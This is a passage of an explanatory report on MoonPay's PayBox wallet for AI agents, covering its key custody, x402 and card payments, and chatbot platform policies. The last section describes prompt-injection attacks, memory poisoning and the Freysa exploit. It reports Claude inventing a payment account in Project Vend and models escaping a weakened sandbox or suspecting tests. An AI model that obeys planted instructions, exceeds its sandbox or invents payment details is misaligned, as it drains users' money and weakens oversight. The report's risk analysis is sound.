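| 2-of-3 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3-of-3, as at MPCVault | 2 | No | Yes |

Only the 2-of-3 wallet in which the provider holds one share lets the user sign without the provider's help. PayBox could be any of the five wallets. The difference hardly matters in daily use, because requests go through PayBox's software, which can refuse them however the shares are divided.

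MoonPay has understandable reasons for keeping this power. Its terms mention sanctions and financial crime, and a payments company that ignored either would soon be in trouble. They also mention "reputational risk", which is much broader. But a refusal can cost the user money if they have borrowed against SOL and the price is falling, because liquidators could take part of the collateral when a repayment is refused.

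By a stricter standard, PayBox gives its users less than full control. In *Building MPC Wallets*, a presentation of work with Coinbase's cryptography team, Lindell (2023) lists as an advantage of self-custody that nobody can censor you or prevent you from using your keys. Someone who relies on PayBox to sign doesn't have this advantage. Sodot makes a similar point in its sales pitch to institutions, urging them to run its key-management software on their own machines to avoid stuck transactions and "vendor risk". PayBox users get Sodot's technology as a hosted service, with MoonPay as their vendor.

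### Taking the key out

Users can get around MoonPay's veto by exporting their private key, which they can do from the PayBox dashboard at any time. MoonPay never gives an exported key to an agent. With the key, a user can open the same address in another wallet app and sign transactions there, even if MoonPay refuses to approve them or goes bankrupt. Export is the best reason to call PayBox non-custodial, since banks and exchanges offer no equivalent.

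Exporting the key only helps users who do it in time, however. The dashboard belongs to MoonPay, and the terms allow the provider to restrict or close an account without notice. The clauses on wallets, PayBox and suspension do not specify whether a user can still export a key after that. If MoonPay's servers went offline for good, a user without a backup might be able to see the tokens on the blockchain but not move them.

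Exporting the key also gives up much of the protection MPC provided. Silence Laboratories' *Export Key* describes the process in a comparable product, where the software combines the shares into the full key and the MPC guarantees end. In the earlier example, this is the step that combines 12 and 5 to get 7. After that, anyone who finds the user's copy of the key can take the money without going through PayBox or its approval screen.

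MoonPay recommends in its terms that users export or back up their key. A user who does this has a complete key in one place, contrary to MoonPay's claim that no complete key exists anywhere. The advice is still good for anyone who keeps more than a small amount in PayBox, as long as the copy stays offline.

### Losing access

A user who loses the passkey and has no exported key depends on MoonPay's recovery process. According to the help pages, users set up recovery when they join, but the pages do not explain how it works. A user who loses a phone may still have the passkey, because Apple and Google can sync passkeys between a person's devices.

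The contract is inconsistent about whether the provider can help recover keys. Its general section on wallets says the provider may sometimes be able to help recover a private key, and refers to encrypted backup materials that the provider may hold. The section on PayBox says the provider cannot recover, reset or reconstruct keys or key shares. A later section on risks says the provider will not store a backup.

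The PayBox section probably prevails, because the general wallet terms apply to PayBox "except as varied by" it. MoonPay's support staff may help more than the contract requires. But a user who has lost the passkey, has no exported key and can't complete the recovery flow has no promise of help from MoonPay, and may never get the money back.

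## Paying sellers through an open standard or through card networks

PayBox can pay dollars from a user's wallet to any seller that accepts x402, the open standard for payments between programs. MoonPay also plans to let agents pay with the user's bank card, which would let them buy from far more shops, but PayBox did not yet offer this at the end of November 2026.

### How an x402 payment works

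The standard builds on HTTP, the rules browsers and other programs use to request things from websites. Every HTTP reply includes a status code, such as 404 for a missing page. Code 402 means "Payment Required". It was little used for decades because programs had no agreed way to pay in response.

A seller can connect to the blockchain directly but will usually leave that to a facilitator, a service that checks payments and submits them. Coinbase's *How x402 works* sets out the sequence, and the *x402 Specification v2* includes sample messages for a purchase of market data. With the figures from those messages, the purchase goes as follows:

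1. The buyer's software requests the data.
2. The seller's server replies with code 402 and its terms. It wants 10000 units of USDC at a given address on a given blockchain, within 60 seconds. USDC has six decimal places, so the price is 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01 USDC, or one cent.
3. The buyer's wallet signs an authorisation. This contains both addresses, the amount, a period of validity (65 seconds in the sample) and a random number that makes it unique. The software repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
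4. The server forwards the authorisation to the facilitator, which checks the signature, the buyer's balance, the amount and the time. It also compares the authorisation with the seller's terms and simulates the transfer.
5. If the payment passes, the server prepares the data.
6. The server asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain, where the USDC program moves one cent from the buyer to the seller.
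7. The server sends the data, along with a receipt that includes the transaction hash.

According to Cloudflare's developer guide, the facilitator never holds the money. The *Exact Scheme* document for Ethereum-type blockchains explains that the facilitator can't redirect the money either, because the buyer's signature covers the address the seller gave. A facilitator could fail to submit the payment, but then the authorisation would expire and the buyer would keep the cent.

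The facilitator can also pay the network fee. On Solana, according to PayAI's *x402 Reference*, the buyer signs only part of the transaction, which lists the facilitator's address as the fee payer. A PayBox user who has USDC but no SOL may be unable to swap tokens, but could still pay a seller this way. The seller must accept both the buyer's token and the blockchain it is on. Coinbase describes USDC as the most common choice, so someone who holds PYUSD may have to swap it first.

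MoonPay has not explained which of these steps PayBox carries out. PayBox must at least produce the signature in step 3, and it probably sends the requests as well. A user who takes ten minutes to answer a notification will miss the 60-second limit, so PayBox probably has to fetch new terms. If the price has changed, MoonPay's rules require a new approval.

The x402 specification leaves budgets to the buyer's software, so it doesn't stop an agent from buying the same one-cent data 10,000 times, for $100 in total. PayBox's spending limit would prevent this only if it applies to total spending.

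The sequence also suits data better than physical goods. A server can withhold data until the money arrives, and the buyer waits a few seconds at most. Someone who orders a kettle pays days before it comes, and the specification has messages for prices, payments and receipts but not for refunds.

### Who runs the standard

Coinbase, a large American crypto exchange, created x402 and has since given it away. On 2 April the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced a new x402 Foundation to look after the standard. On 14 July the Linux Foundation (2026) reported that this body was fully active, with 40 members, and that Coinbase had completed the handover. (Coinbase's *x402 Foundation* dates the handover to April.)

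Seventeen of the 40 members are premier members, including MoonPay, Coinbase, Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google. The Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement* sets their fee at $200,000 a year and gives each one seat on the governing board. The 18 general members share one seat. MoonPay therefore has one of the board's 18 votes, the same as Visa.

The board controls the budget, publicity and any programme for certifying products. It has no power over technical decisions, which follow a separate charter, so a member can't buy a change to the protocol with its fee. Large companies can still gain influence by supplying engineers. Under the agreement, providing two full-time technical staff is one way to qualify for premier membership.

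The Block counted Anthropic among the standard's backers when PayBox launched, but the July membership list includes neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. The companies whose chatbots PayBox depends on therefore had no seat on the board then.

### Buying from sellers that don't take crypto

A PayBox user can buy a kettle on Amazon even if Amazon doesn't accept USDC, because an intermediary can take the stablecoins and place the order. Of PayBox's first three integrations, Purch has documented this process best, in code it published when the service was still a hackathon project.

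In that early version, the agent sends Purch the product's web address, the buyer's email and delivery address, and the paying wallet's address. Purch replies with code 402, and the wallet pays to have the request processed. Purch then creates an order with another company, Crossmint, and sends back a prepared Solana transaction with the order marked as pending. The wallet apparently has to sign this second transaction to pay for the kettle itself. The split makes sense because Purch can set in advance a price for handling a request but needs a quote for each product.

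Crossmint provides the link to ordinary shops. According to Crossmint's *Inventory*, agents can use its service to buy more than a billion products from Amazon, Shopify stores, airlines and others, with Crossmint as the merchant of record, the company that formally sells to the customer and takes the payment. Crossmint's developer instructions show orders paid in USDC from an agent's wallet. Crossmint presumably then pays Amazon in ordinary money, so Amazon never has to handle crypto.

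If PayBox still uses Purch in this way, PayBox's rules on which sellers an agent may pay would probably apply to Purch or Crossmint, not to Amazon. A user who allowed Purch in order to buy groceries would also have allowed television purchases, up to the spending limit. Refunds would probably have to come through the companies in between. In the published version, Purch's database stored each buyer's email next to their wallet address. Because blockchain records are public, anyone with that database could look up what else the buyer had done from the same address.

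Roberts wrote that the other two integrations would let PayBox users pay Resy, a restaurant booking service, to hold a table, and buy flights through BRIJ. Neither Roberts nor MoonPay's release explains how the money reaches the restaurant or the airline. AgentRes probably passes on a deposit or charges a booking fee, and the diner pays for the meal at the restaurant as usual. BRIJ probably takes stablecoins and buys the ticket as other travel services do.

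The Block's *Travala unveils agentic AI travel protocol with gasless USDC payments on Base* (2026) describes a travel agency that lets AI agents book rooms at more than 2.2 million hotels and pay over x402. Achmedovas, who built a similar booking tool called Trip1, explains that the transfer settles in about two seconds and the server then continues with the booking. If someone else takes the last room in the meantime, the guest has already paid and needs the booking service to return the money. Coinbase's sequence avoids this problem for small digital purchases by having the server do the work before it settles the payment.

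Agents can also buy from ordinary shops with gift cards. The Paypers reports that Cryptorefills, a Dutch company, sells gift cards and mobile top-ups for USDC over x402.

Some sellers accept x402 themselves, so no company has to buy from them on the customer's behalf. MoonPay runs a checkout service for these sellers called MoonPay Commerce, and tells developers that agents can pay its merchants in USDC. The service works on six blockchains, five of which PayBox supports. In its x402 instructions, MoonPay sensibly tells developers to confirm the amount, blockchain and recipient with the user before every payment, but PayBox's autonomous mode is designed to skip that confirmation.

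### Paying by card

Giving an AI agent a card number is risky because anyone who obtains the number can try it at other shops. Card networks solved a similar problem for phone payments with tokens. A token is a substitute number that the network links to the real card, so neither the shop nor the agent needs the real number. When the shop submits the token, the network looks up the card, and the bank that issued the card approves or declines the payment.

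MoonPay plans PayBox tokens that work only for a particular seller, amount and currency, and that expire after a set time or number of uses. An agent buying $90 shoes, for example, could receive a token that works once, at that shop, for up to $90. A thief who copied the token after the purchase couldn't use it. MoonPay also plans one-time virtual cards, which would presumably let an agent fill in an ordinary checkout form at a shop that hasn't prepared for AI.

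MoonPay wrote in its launch release that card payments run through "Visa's agentic commerce protocol". It probably meant Visa Intelligent Commerce, a Visa programme that other crypto companies have joined. PYMNTS's *Alchemy Teams With Visa on AI Agent Payment Stack* (2026) reports that Alchemy, which provides software for blockchain developers, connected its card for agents to the programme in June.

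The release described card payments in the present tense, but MoonPay told users in its FAQs that card support was "coming in Phase 2". When PayBox came to Grok a month after the launch, The Paypers again described card payments as running through Visa. On 27 November, however, MoonPay's main help page still listed cards for a future release and only wallets and secrets as available.

The help page is the better evidence, because MoonPay wrote it for people setting up the product, who would notice if the option were missing. MoonPay hasn't announced a launch of card payments since, so PayBox users most likely still can't pay sellers by card. They can use a card to buy crypto for the wallet, but the seller then receives crypto, and the purchase lacks the protections of a card payment. Users could also store a card number among their PayBox secrets, but the agent would then receive the full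 number, which tokens are meant to prevent.

MoonPay has a working card for agents outside PayBox, the MoonAgents Card, which launched in May. According to MoonPay (2026), the user lets a program on the blockchain draw on their stablecoins. When the agent buys something, a card company called Monavate takes the amount needed from the user's wallet, converts it to ordinary money and pays through Mastercard. If the payment fails, the stablecoins go back to the wallet. The seller sees a normal card payment and needs no x402 software. At launch, the card was available only to customers in the United Kingdom and Latin America, who had to use MoonPay's command-line tool and pass an identity check to get it.

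### Open rails or existing customers

In an email to Roberts, Prasad contrasted PayBox with the products of "the giants", promising "your own money, on open rails, reaching everything the walled versions can't". The case for open rails is strongest for sellers that card companies serve badly. A programmer who wants to sell weather data to AI agents can start taking x402 payments without opening an account or getting anyone's approval, and can charge one cent. A one-cent card payment makes little sense because card processors usually charge a fixed fee larger than the price. According to crypto.news, an x402 transfer on the Base blockchain costs less than a cent.

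Users can also lend on Aave or swap tokens from the same PayBox wallet, which no card lets them do. A user who dislikes MoonPay can export the key and move the money to another x402 wallet.

Roberts wrote that PayBox can make a payment without MoonPay's permission. That is true of x402 but not of PayBox, because MoonPay's terms let it decline to sign a payment. A wallet built on x402 can favour some sellers even though the standard doesn't.

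The giants also use the open rails, which weakens Prasad's contrast. Coinbase invented x402 and offers accounts that agents can use to pay over it. In May, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, added x402 payments to its tools for building agents, with wallets from Coinbase or Stripe that customers can fund with stablecoins or ordinary money. AWS's *Agents that transact* says that developers can follow every transaction in the logs they already use and that AWS will support more payment protocols. In the Linux Foundation's July announcement, Visa executive Rubail Birwadker similarly said that commerce would not run on a single agent, protocol or payment method.

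Because x402 is an open standard, MoonPay can reach every seller that uses it, but so can its rivals. MetaMask, a popular crypto wallet, already has a comparable tool. MetaMask's *Pay for paywalled APIs (x402)* describes an agent that shows the user the token, amount, blockchain and recipient, and pays after the user approves. Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments* supports both x402 and another payment standard, MPP. If many sellers choose MPP instead, a wallet that pays only over x402 won't be able to pay them.

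Prasad's example of a dinner reservation is also weak. Resy lets people in the United States book tables in ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *Resy* page offers the same service in Claude. Neither requires a crypto wallet. For flights, TravelMole's *Mindtrip unveils end-to-end AI flight booking experience* (2026) describes a rival chat service that uses PayPal's tools for agent purchases.

The card companies' main argument is that most online shops take cards. x402 reaches those shops only through companies such as Crossmint. Customers also already have cards, and Roberts noted that Visa and Robinhood can offer AI shopping to their many existing customers. Robinhood, a brokerage app, has a tool that lets users give agents money for shopping. A cardholder can also dispute a charge with the card provider.

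Spending controls are less of an advantage for cards, since PayBox has them too. But PayBox's limits depend on MoonPay's software. If Visa enforces the limits on a card token, they will hold even when the wallet company's software fails.

Businesses are also giving their agents cards. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) reports that the business financial services providers Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate are issuing corporate cards that agents can use to pay vendors, book travel and buy supplies.

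The table compares the main options. Where a provider has not published a detail, the entry gives the most likely answer, marked as probable.

| Option | Who holds the money | What the agent sees | Where it can pay | Can the buyer reverse a payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PayBox wallet | The user, though MoonPay can refuse to sign | A signature or transaction hash | x402 sellers and DeFi services | No, but the seller may refund it |
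| PayBox card (not yet available) | The user's bank or card issuer | A restricted token or one-time card number | Probably most online shops that take the card | Through a card dispute |
| MoonAgents Card | The user, until the moment of purchase | Probably the virtual card's details | Online shops that take Mastercard | Probably through a card dispute |
| Coinbase or Stripe wallet on AWS | Depends on the wallet | Never the private key | x402 sellers | No, but the seller may refund it |
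| MetaMask's agent wallet | The user | The payment terms, never the private key | x402 sellers, among other uses | No, but the seller may refund it |
| Corporate card for agents | Probably the employer, or a lender if it is a credit card | Depends on the provider | Vendors that take the card | Probably through a card dispute |

For ordinary shopping, cards are the better choice for now, and MoonPay's plan to add them suggests it sees the need. PayBox makes more sense for people who already own crypto or want an agent to buy data in tiny amounts. Combining its wallet with a Visa card under one set of rules would be more useful than either alone, but so far users have only the wallet.

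Prasad also told Roberts that nobody joined Venmo, the American payment app, because of ACH, the bank transfer network behind it. Prasad's view is that people will come to PayBox because their AI "can finally finish the job". That is probably right about customers, but it weakens the argument for an open standard, because someone who only wants to book a restaurant table has no reason to prefer a stablecoin wallet to the Resy connector.

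## What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

PayBox depends on OpenAI and Anthropic, which decide what software their chatbots may use. Both companies generally keep software that transfers cryptocurrency out of their public directories. MoonPay instead offers PayBox as a custom connector that users add themselves. Anthropic's directory rules don't cover custom connectors, but OpenAI's developer terms do, and as written they forbid crypto transfers. None of the three companies appears to have explained publicly how PayBox fits with those terms.

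### Directory listings and custom connectors

A chatbot's directory works much like an app store. Developers submit their software, the AI company checks it, and users find it by searching. A custom connector needs no review or listing, because the user enters the address of the developer's server. According to Anthropic's *Directory vs custom*, listed and custom connectors run on the same technology and sign users in the same way, so a custom connector can do almost everything a listed one can.

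Claude's directory labels connectors as Community or Verified. Anthropic scans each submission automatically and lists it as Community by default. It may later select especially useful connectors for closer review and the Verified label.

| | Verified | Community | Custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's check | Automatic scan and a test of each tool | Automatic scan, sometimes with a human review | None |
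| How users find it | By searching the directory, or through a suggestion from Claude | By searching the directory, or through a suggestion from Claude | By entering its address, or following a link that fills it in |
| What Claude shows | A checkmark | A reminder that Anthropic has not reviewed it in depth | A notice, if a link filled in the address |

Anthropic tells users that its Verified label is not a security audit and that a developer can change a connector's tools after the review.

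PayBox was still a custom connector in late November 2026, when MoonPay was telling users of both chatbots to add it by its address. MoonPay's announcements of 29 July, 31 August and 8 September describe the same method. Before the launch, Roberts had described searching for PayBox. Roberts may have been referring to a listing that MoonPay hoped for, or may have been simplifying, since people add custom connectors from the same menu.

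### Anthropic's rules

In its Software Directory Policy of 15 April, Anthropic (2026) excludes software that transfers money, cryptocurrency or other financial assets, or that carries out financial transactions for users. The only exception is software with Anthropic's express written permission. Anthropic's *Review criteria*, a developer checklist that was online in late November, applies the same exclusion to both labels.

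The exclusion predates the April policy. In an earlier version, Anthropic wrote that it "will revisit" such restrictions as the directory evolved, but it now writes that it "may" do so.

The directory does include some payment software, such as a PayPal connector whose tools include "pay_order" and "create_refund". Anthropic has not explained why the exclusion doesn't apply to it. PayPal may have written permission, or Anthropic may see the connector as a tool for merchants, since most of its functions deal with things like invoices, disputes and subscriptions.

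Software that only reads payment data faces fewer obstacles. Customers of Pagos, a payments data company, used to add a custom connector to ask Claude about their transactions and refunds. Greenwood reports in *Introducing the New Pagos Connector in Claude* that Pagos now has a Community listing.

The policy covers only software in Anthropic's directories, so it doesn't stop anyone from adding PayBox by its address. Anthropic suggests that developers list a connector with safe defaults and give business customers a separate address with greater permissions to add as a custom connector. MoonPay could perhaps list a version of PayBox that only reads balances. Coinbase's *Wallet MCP* describes a tool that users also add to Claude as a custom connector, and that can send funds, swap tokens and pay over x402. Coinbase requires the user's approval for every action that changes something.

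Anthropic's general *Usage Policy* still applies to PayBox users. It does not ban crypto transfers as such, but it makes users responsible for what their agents do through connected systems. If Claude gives someone a personalised recommendation to buy, sell or choose among digital assets, the policy requires a qualified person to review it before anyone relies on it. No review is required when Claude carries out a decision that a person has already made.

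"Swap $100 of PYUSD to SOL" is probably exempt, because the user has chosen both tokens and the amount. "Maximize yield using Aave", another of MoonPay's sample requests, is harder to classify because Claude has to work out which token to lend and how much, which looks more like advice. The user's passkey approval might not count as a qualified review, since Anthropic requires the reviewer to have the training or experience to judge the recommendation. It is unclear how Anthropic applies this rule to people who invest only their own money.

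### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, undated but online in November 2026, set the conditions for listing a plugin in the directory that ChatGPT shares with Codex. They prohibit "execution of money transfers, crypto transfers, or investment trades". OpenAI lists this among fraudulent, deceptive or high-risk services, alongside forged documents and identity theft. Presumably it considers crypto transfers high-risk, not necessarily fraudulent.

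Other parts of the guidelines would make it hard to list PayBox. Plugins can sell only physical goods for now, which excludes tokens and digital subscriptions. They also can't collect or process passwords or API keys, which PayBox stores as secrets.

These guidelines cover only plugins in the directory, but OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) define "Apps" to include custom connectors that people create in ChatGPT's developer mode, which is how MoonPay tells users to add PayBox. Apps must not "initiate, execute, or otherwise facilitate" transfers of money or cryptocurrency, or other financial transactions, through OpenAI's services. The wording isn't limited to trading, so it seems to cover a stablecoin payment to a restaurant as well as a swap.

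OpenAI dated these terms 17 December 2025 and still had them online in June 2026, the month before PayBox launched. It may have changed them since.

The terms alone can't establish that anyone has broken them, because OpenAI can make a separate written agreement with a developer, and such agreements are often private.

It is also unclear whom the terms would bind. They apply to whoever creates the app, even if it connects to "another service" rather than the creator's own. MoonPay built and runs the PayBox server, but each user creates the connector in their own ChatGPT account. On a literal reading, a user who follows MoonPay's instructions may be accepting developer terms that most people would never think to read. They include a promise to cover OpenAI's losses if a third party makes a claim over the app. OpenAI probably wrote the terms with software companies in mind, but they don't exempt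 ordinary users.

### The MoonPay app that OpenAI did list

PYMNTS's *OpenAI and MoonPay Let ChatGPT Users Buy Crypto Without Leaving Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI had accepted MoonPay's May 2026 app into ChatGPT's directory. The app only prepares a checkout link. The Paypers' *MoonPay launches crypto buying app inside ChatGPT* lists the crypto exchanges Kraken and OKX among the other companies with apps in the directory. MoonPay told The Paypers that its app was the only one that let people buy crypto instead of just looking up blockchain data.

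The listing shows that OpenAI doesn't reject every crypto-related app. But the listing seems to conflict with the December terms, which let apps send users to an outside checkout but prohibit apps from facilitating purchases of digital currencies. OpenAI may have decided that preparing a link doesn't count as facilitating a purchase, or it may have given MoonPay an exception.

PayBox goes further than the May app because the chatbot submits the transaction itself. The practical difference is fairly small in the strictest approval mode, where the user still has to approve each payment on a screen outside the chat, but large in autonomous mode, where a payment can go through without anyone looking at it. OpenAI's acceptance of the May app is therefore weak evidence that it would accept PayBox.

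### Permission and endorsement

MoonPay does not mention permission from OpenAI or Anthropic in its launch release, and it does not call them partners. Neither company appears to have commented publicly on PayBox. They may have given permission privately, or they may have taken no action.

Nothing public suggests that either company endorses PayBox. OpenAI's terms forbid developers from implying its endorsement without its written agreement. Anthropic says in its *Partnership FAQ* that it won't recommend one connector over another, so a listing in Claude's directory would not be an endorsement. Anthropic reportedly backs the x402 payment standard, but that doesn't mean it backs every wallet that uses it.

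### Are the limits reasonable?

Neither company has published a detailed argument for keeping crypto transfers out of its directory. OpenAI says plugins must avoid high-risk behaviour that could expose users to "harm, fraud, or misuse". It also requires every plugin to be suitable for users aged 13 to 17, because it has yet to add the age checks it wants for adult services. A tool that borrows against crypto would have difficulty meeting that standard. In its notes for developers, Anthropic requires explicit confirmation from the user before a finance connector does anything irreversible, which would include a crypto transfer.

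Another reason is how Claude's directory works. Most listings need to pass only an automatic scan, which can't reliably tell an honest wallet from one whose developer plans to steal the deposits later. Anthropic says Claude can suggest connectors the user hasn't named, except for shopping, so a listing also brings in users who weren't looking for the product. A bad wallet found this way could take everything the user puts in it, while a bad note-taking connector might leak some notes. Prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for the chatbot in a web page or email, is a risk even when the wallet's developer is honest.

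Prasad's complaint about "the giants" and their walled payment systems is partly justified in OpenAI's case. OpenAI is testing its own Instant Checkout with selected marketplaces and doesn't let plugins embed anyone else's checkout, so it writes the rules for products that compete with one of its own. That conflict of interest doesn't prove that the rule on crypto transfers is self-serving, and the risks are enough to explain it. The complaint is weaker against Anthropic, which charges nothing for listings and takes no payment for recommendations.

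A more practical objection is that the exclusion sends people to the route with the fewest checks. Someone who wants a crypto wallet in Claude has to copy a server address from a web page, and a scammer can publish a convincing page with a different address. The passkey protects an existing PayBox wallet from such a page, but not a new customer who opens an account with the imitation and sends money to it. A directory listing would at least give people a place to look for the real PayBox.

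On balance, the exclusion is sensible as long as most listings get only an automatic scan. It would be harder to defend as a permanent rule, because people can already connect wallets without review. A better long-term rule would be to list wallets after a human review if they require the user to approve every transaction. Coinbase's tool already requires that approval, and so does PayBox in its strictest mode.

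### What this means for users

Users have to judge for themselves whether to trust PayBox. Anthropic hasn't reviewed it, and MoonPay can change its tools at any time. OpenAI's service terms say that people use apps at their own risk and should not add one they don't know and trust. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) quotes these terms from a copy made in October.

Connecting PayBox to Claude also gives Anthropic some information about the user's finances, because Anthropic logs what Claude sends to a connector and what comes back. The logs would presumably include wallet balances and transaction details. They would also include any password that PayBox releases to Claude in raw form, which is another reason not to store important passwords in PayBox. Anthropic doesn't train on consumers' data unless they opt in.

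Either company could end the arrangement. OpenAI reserves the right to remove any app at any time, for any reason, and it can suspend a developer immediately if it decides an app creates a risk of harm. Anthropic can limit or close the account of a user it suspects of violating its policy. It could probably also block PayBox for everyone, since Claude's calls to connectors come from Anthropic's servers.

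A user who lost the connection would keep their money and could still export the private key or connect another AI to PayBox. MoonPay describes PayBox as "platform-neutral" and says it works with any agent that can hold an API key and make secure web requests. PayBox Desktop would be a poor fallback because it comes with coding agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic.

Losing the connector while the price of SOL was falling could still hurt someone who has borrowed against SOL and relies on ChatGPT to watch the loan. Such borrowers would be safer learning beforehand how to repay without the chatbot.

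## Whether a deceived assistant can spend the money

If a PayBox user has turned on autonomous mode, a deceived assistant can spend their money without asking. In the strictest approval mode, it can only request a payment, and the user has to notice that something is wrong. The private key stays safe in both cases.

In its launch release, MoonPay traces most fraud in agent payments to three sources: a stolen credential that works anywhere, a leaked card number, and a single system that can move funds once someone breaks into it. MoonPay addresses these with split keys, card tokens and single-use approvals. Critics object that a thief may not need any of these routes. If the assistant itself requests a bad payment, the request comes from the right agent client with valid credentials, so it looks legitimate to PayBox. Bitcoinist's *MoonPay Launches PayBox Tool For Crypto Payments Inside Grok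 AI Chats* lists mistaken prompts, spoofing and user consent among the risks of paying by chat.

MoonPay replies that money moves only according to the user's rules. This is true if the software works, but a rule that allows any payment up to $100 also allows a fraudulent one. The dispute is therefore about how often assistants make mistakes and how much the rules let them spend when they do.

An assistant can make a wrong payment because someone deceives it or because it makes a mistake. PayBox can't distinguish the two, but the losses differ. A mistake usually happens once, and the money may go to an honest seller who will return it. An attacker chooses who receives the money and will repeat whatever works.

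### How often prompt injection works

The main way to deceive an assistant is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the AI reads. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the web pages it looks up as one stream of text, and can mistake text on a page for the user's instructions. If a user asks Claude to find and buy cheap headphones, Claude has to read pages written by strangers, which could contain planted instructions.

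AI companies test for this by giving a model an ordinary task, planting a hostile instruction along the way and counting how often the model obeys it. They publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets and whether the model runs with safeguards, which are extra software such as a filter that looks for planted instructions.

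How easily Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, can be deceived depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt to deceive it succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

Persistence helps attackers, though less than simple probability would suggest. The security firm Gray Swan tested the earlier Opus 4.5 with strong attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, one attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

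1 − (1 − 0.047)^*k*

which is 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower, probably because some scenarios resist nearly every attack while others give way early.

Later models resist prompt injection much better. The table includes figures from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

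| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Web browser, up to 100 attempts per environment by an attacker that adapts | 8.0% of attempts without safeguards, 1.4% with improved ones | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser, rate per attempt | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
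| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's general test | 3.1% on one attempt, 20.0% within 15 | Schneier |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of instructions planted in outside material | 2.87% | Cross |

Not all the rows are comparable. Opus 4.8 has a higher rate without safeguards than Opus 4.5, but Anthropic probably made the attacks harder between the two tests, since the older Sonnet 4.6 scored 50.7% in the same comparison as Opus 4.8. The 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol comes from OpenAI's own test, so it doesn't show whether that model is safer than Opus 5.

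In its September system card, Anthropic reported a further improvement over its earlier models on an external test of resistance to planted instructions. But security researcher Schneier argues that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, and OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

There are also reasons to expect PayBox to do worse than the best of these results. Anthropic's 0% comes from tests of its own browser software, while PayBox is a custom connector that Anthropic hasn't reviewed. OpenAI tested connectors for GPT-5.5, but only with attacks it already knew, according to VentureBeat. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses longer business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has an interest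 in finding weaknesses, but its tasks are closer to what a PayBox user might request.

Test results may also overstate how well the newest models behave. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

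Even a low rate can pay off for an attacker who reaches many people. Suppose 10,000 assistants running GPT-6 Sol read the same hostile page, and each has a PayBox wallet in autonomous mode. At 2.87%, about 287 would obey. If each then paid $100, the attacker would collect $28,700. (The number of wallets is invented, and obeying an instruction in a test isn't the same as completing a payment.)

### Experiments with agents that handle money

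Most prompt injection tests don't involve spending, but *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated an economy in which AI agents bought from businesses run by other AI agents. Some businesses invented credentials or customer reviews, and others planted instructions for the buying agents. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these tactics, but the planted instructions led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the dishonest businesses.

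Both models are old by now, but the gap between them matters because PayBox accepts any agent that can use its interface, so a user's protection depends on which AI they connect. The simulation lacked PayBox's other defences. Its agents paid with pretend money and didn't need a person to approve each purchase.

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan and colleagues (2025) planted false information in the stored memory of an agent built with ElizaOS, a free toolkit for crypto agents. The agent later sent crypto to an address the researchers had chosen. This kind of attack is hard to spot because the conversation where the payment happens can look normal. With PayBox in its strictest mode, the attacker's address would appear on the approval screen. In autonomous mode, the user might first see it in the log.

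The best-known experiment on plain error is *Project Vend* (2025), in which Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The shop lost money. Claude sold some goods below cost, gave discounts to staff who asked for them, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Claude was taking payments, whereas a PayBox assistant makes them, but inventing payment details would be worse on a blockchain because an invented address may belong to nobody, and then no one can send the money back.

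An assistant may also exceed its permissions while trying to help. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, which is meant to isolate software from the rest of a computer, and gave it more than 1,800 tasks, most of which it could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. PayBox users who keep client keys on a computer should therefore avoid leaving a key with a broad grant where an agent with a narrow one could find it.

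### Losses by crypto agents

Crypto agents have already lost real money, though the causes vary. In the most famous case, a game in November 2024, an agent called Freysa guarded a prize fund under orders never to release it, and members of the public paid to send it messages. The sender of the 482nd message misled it about what its payment function did, and it handed over about $47,000. The organisers wanted someone to win, so this was not an ordinary theft, but it shows what can happen when one model controls a whole fund and attackers can keep trying. PayBox's spending limit would have stopped such a payment or sent it to the user for approval.

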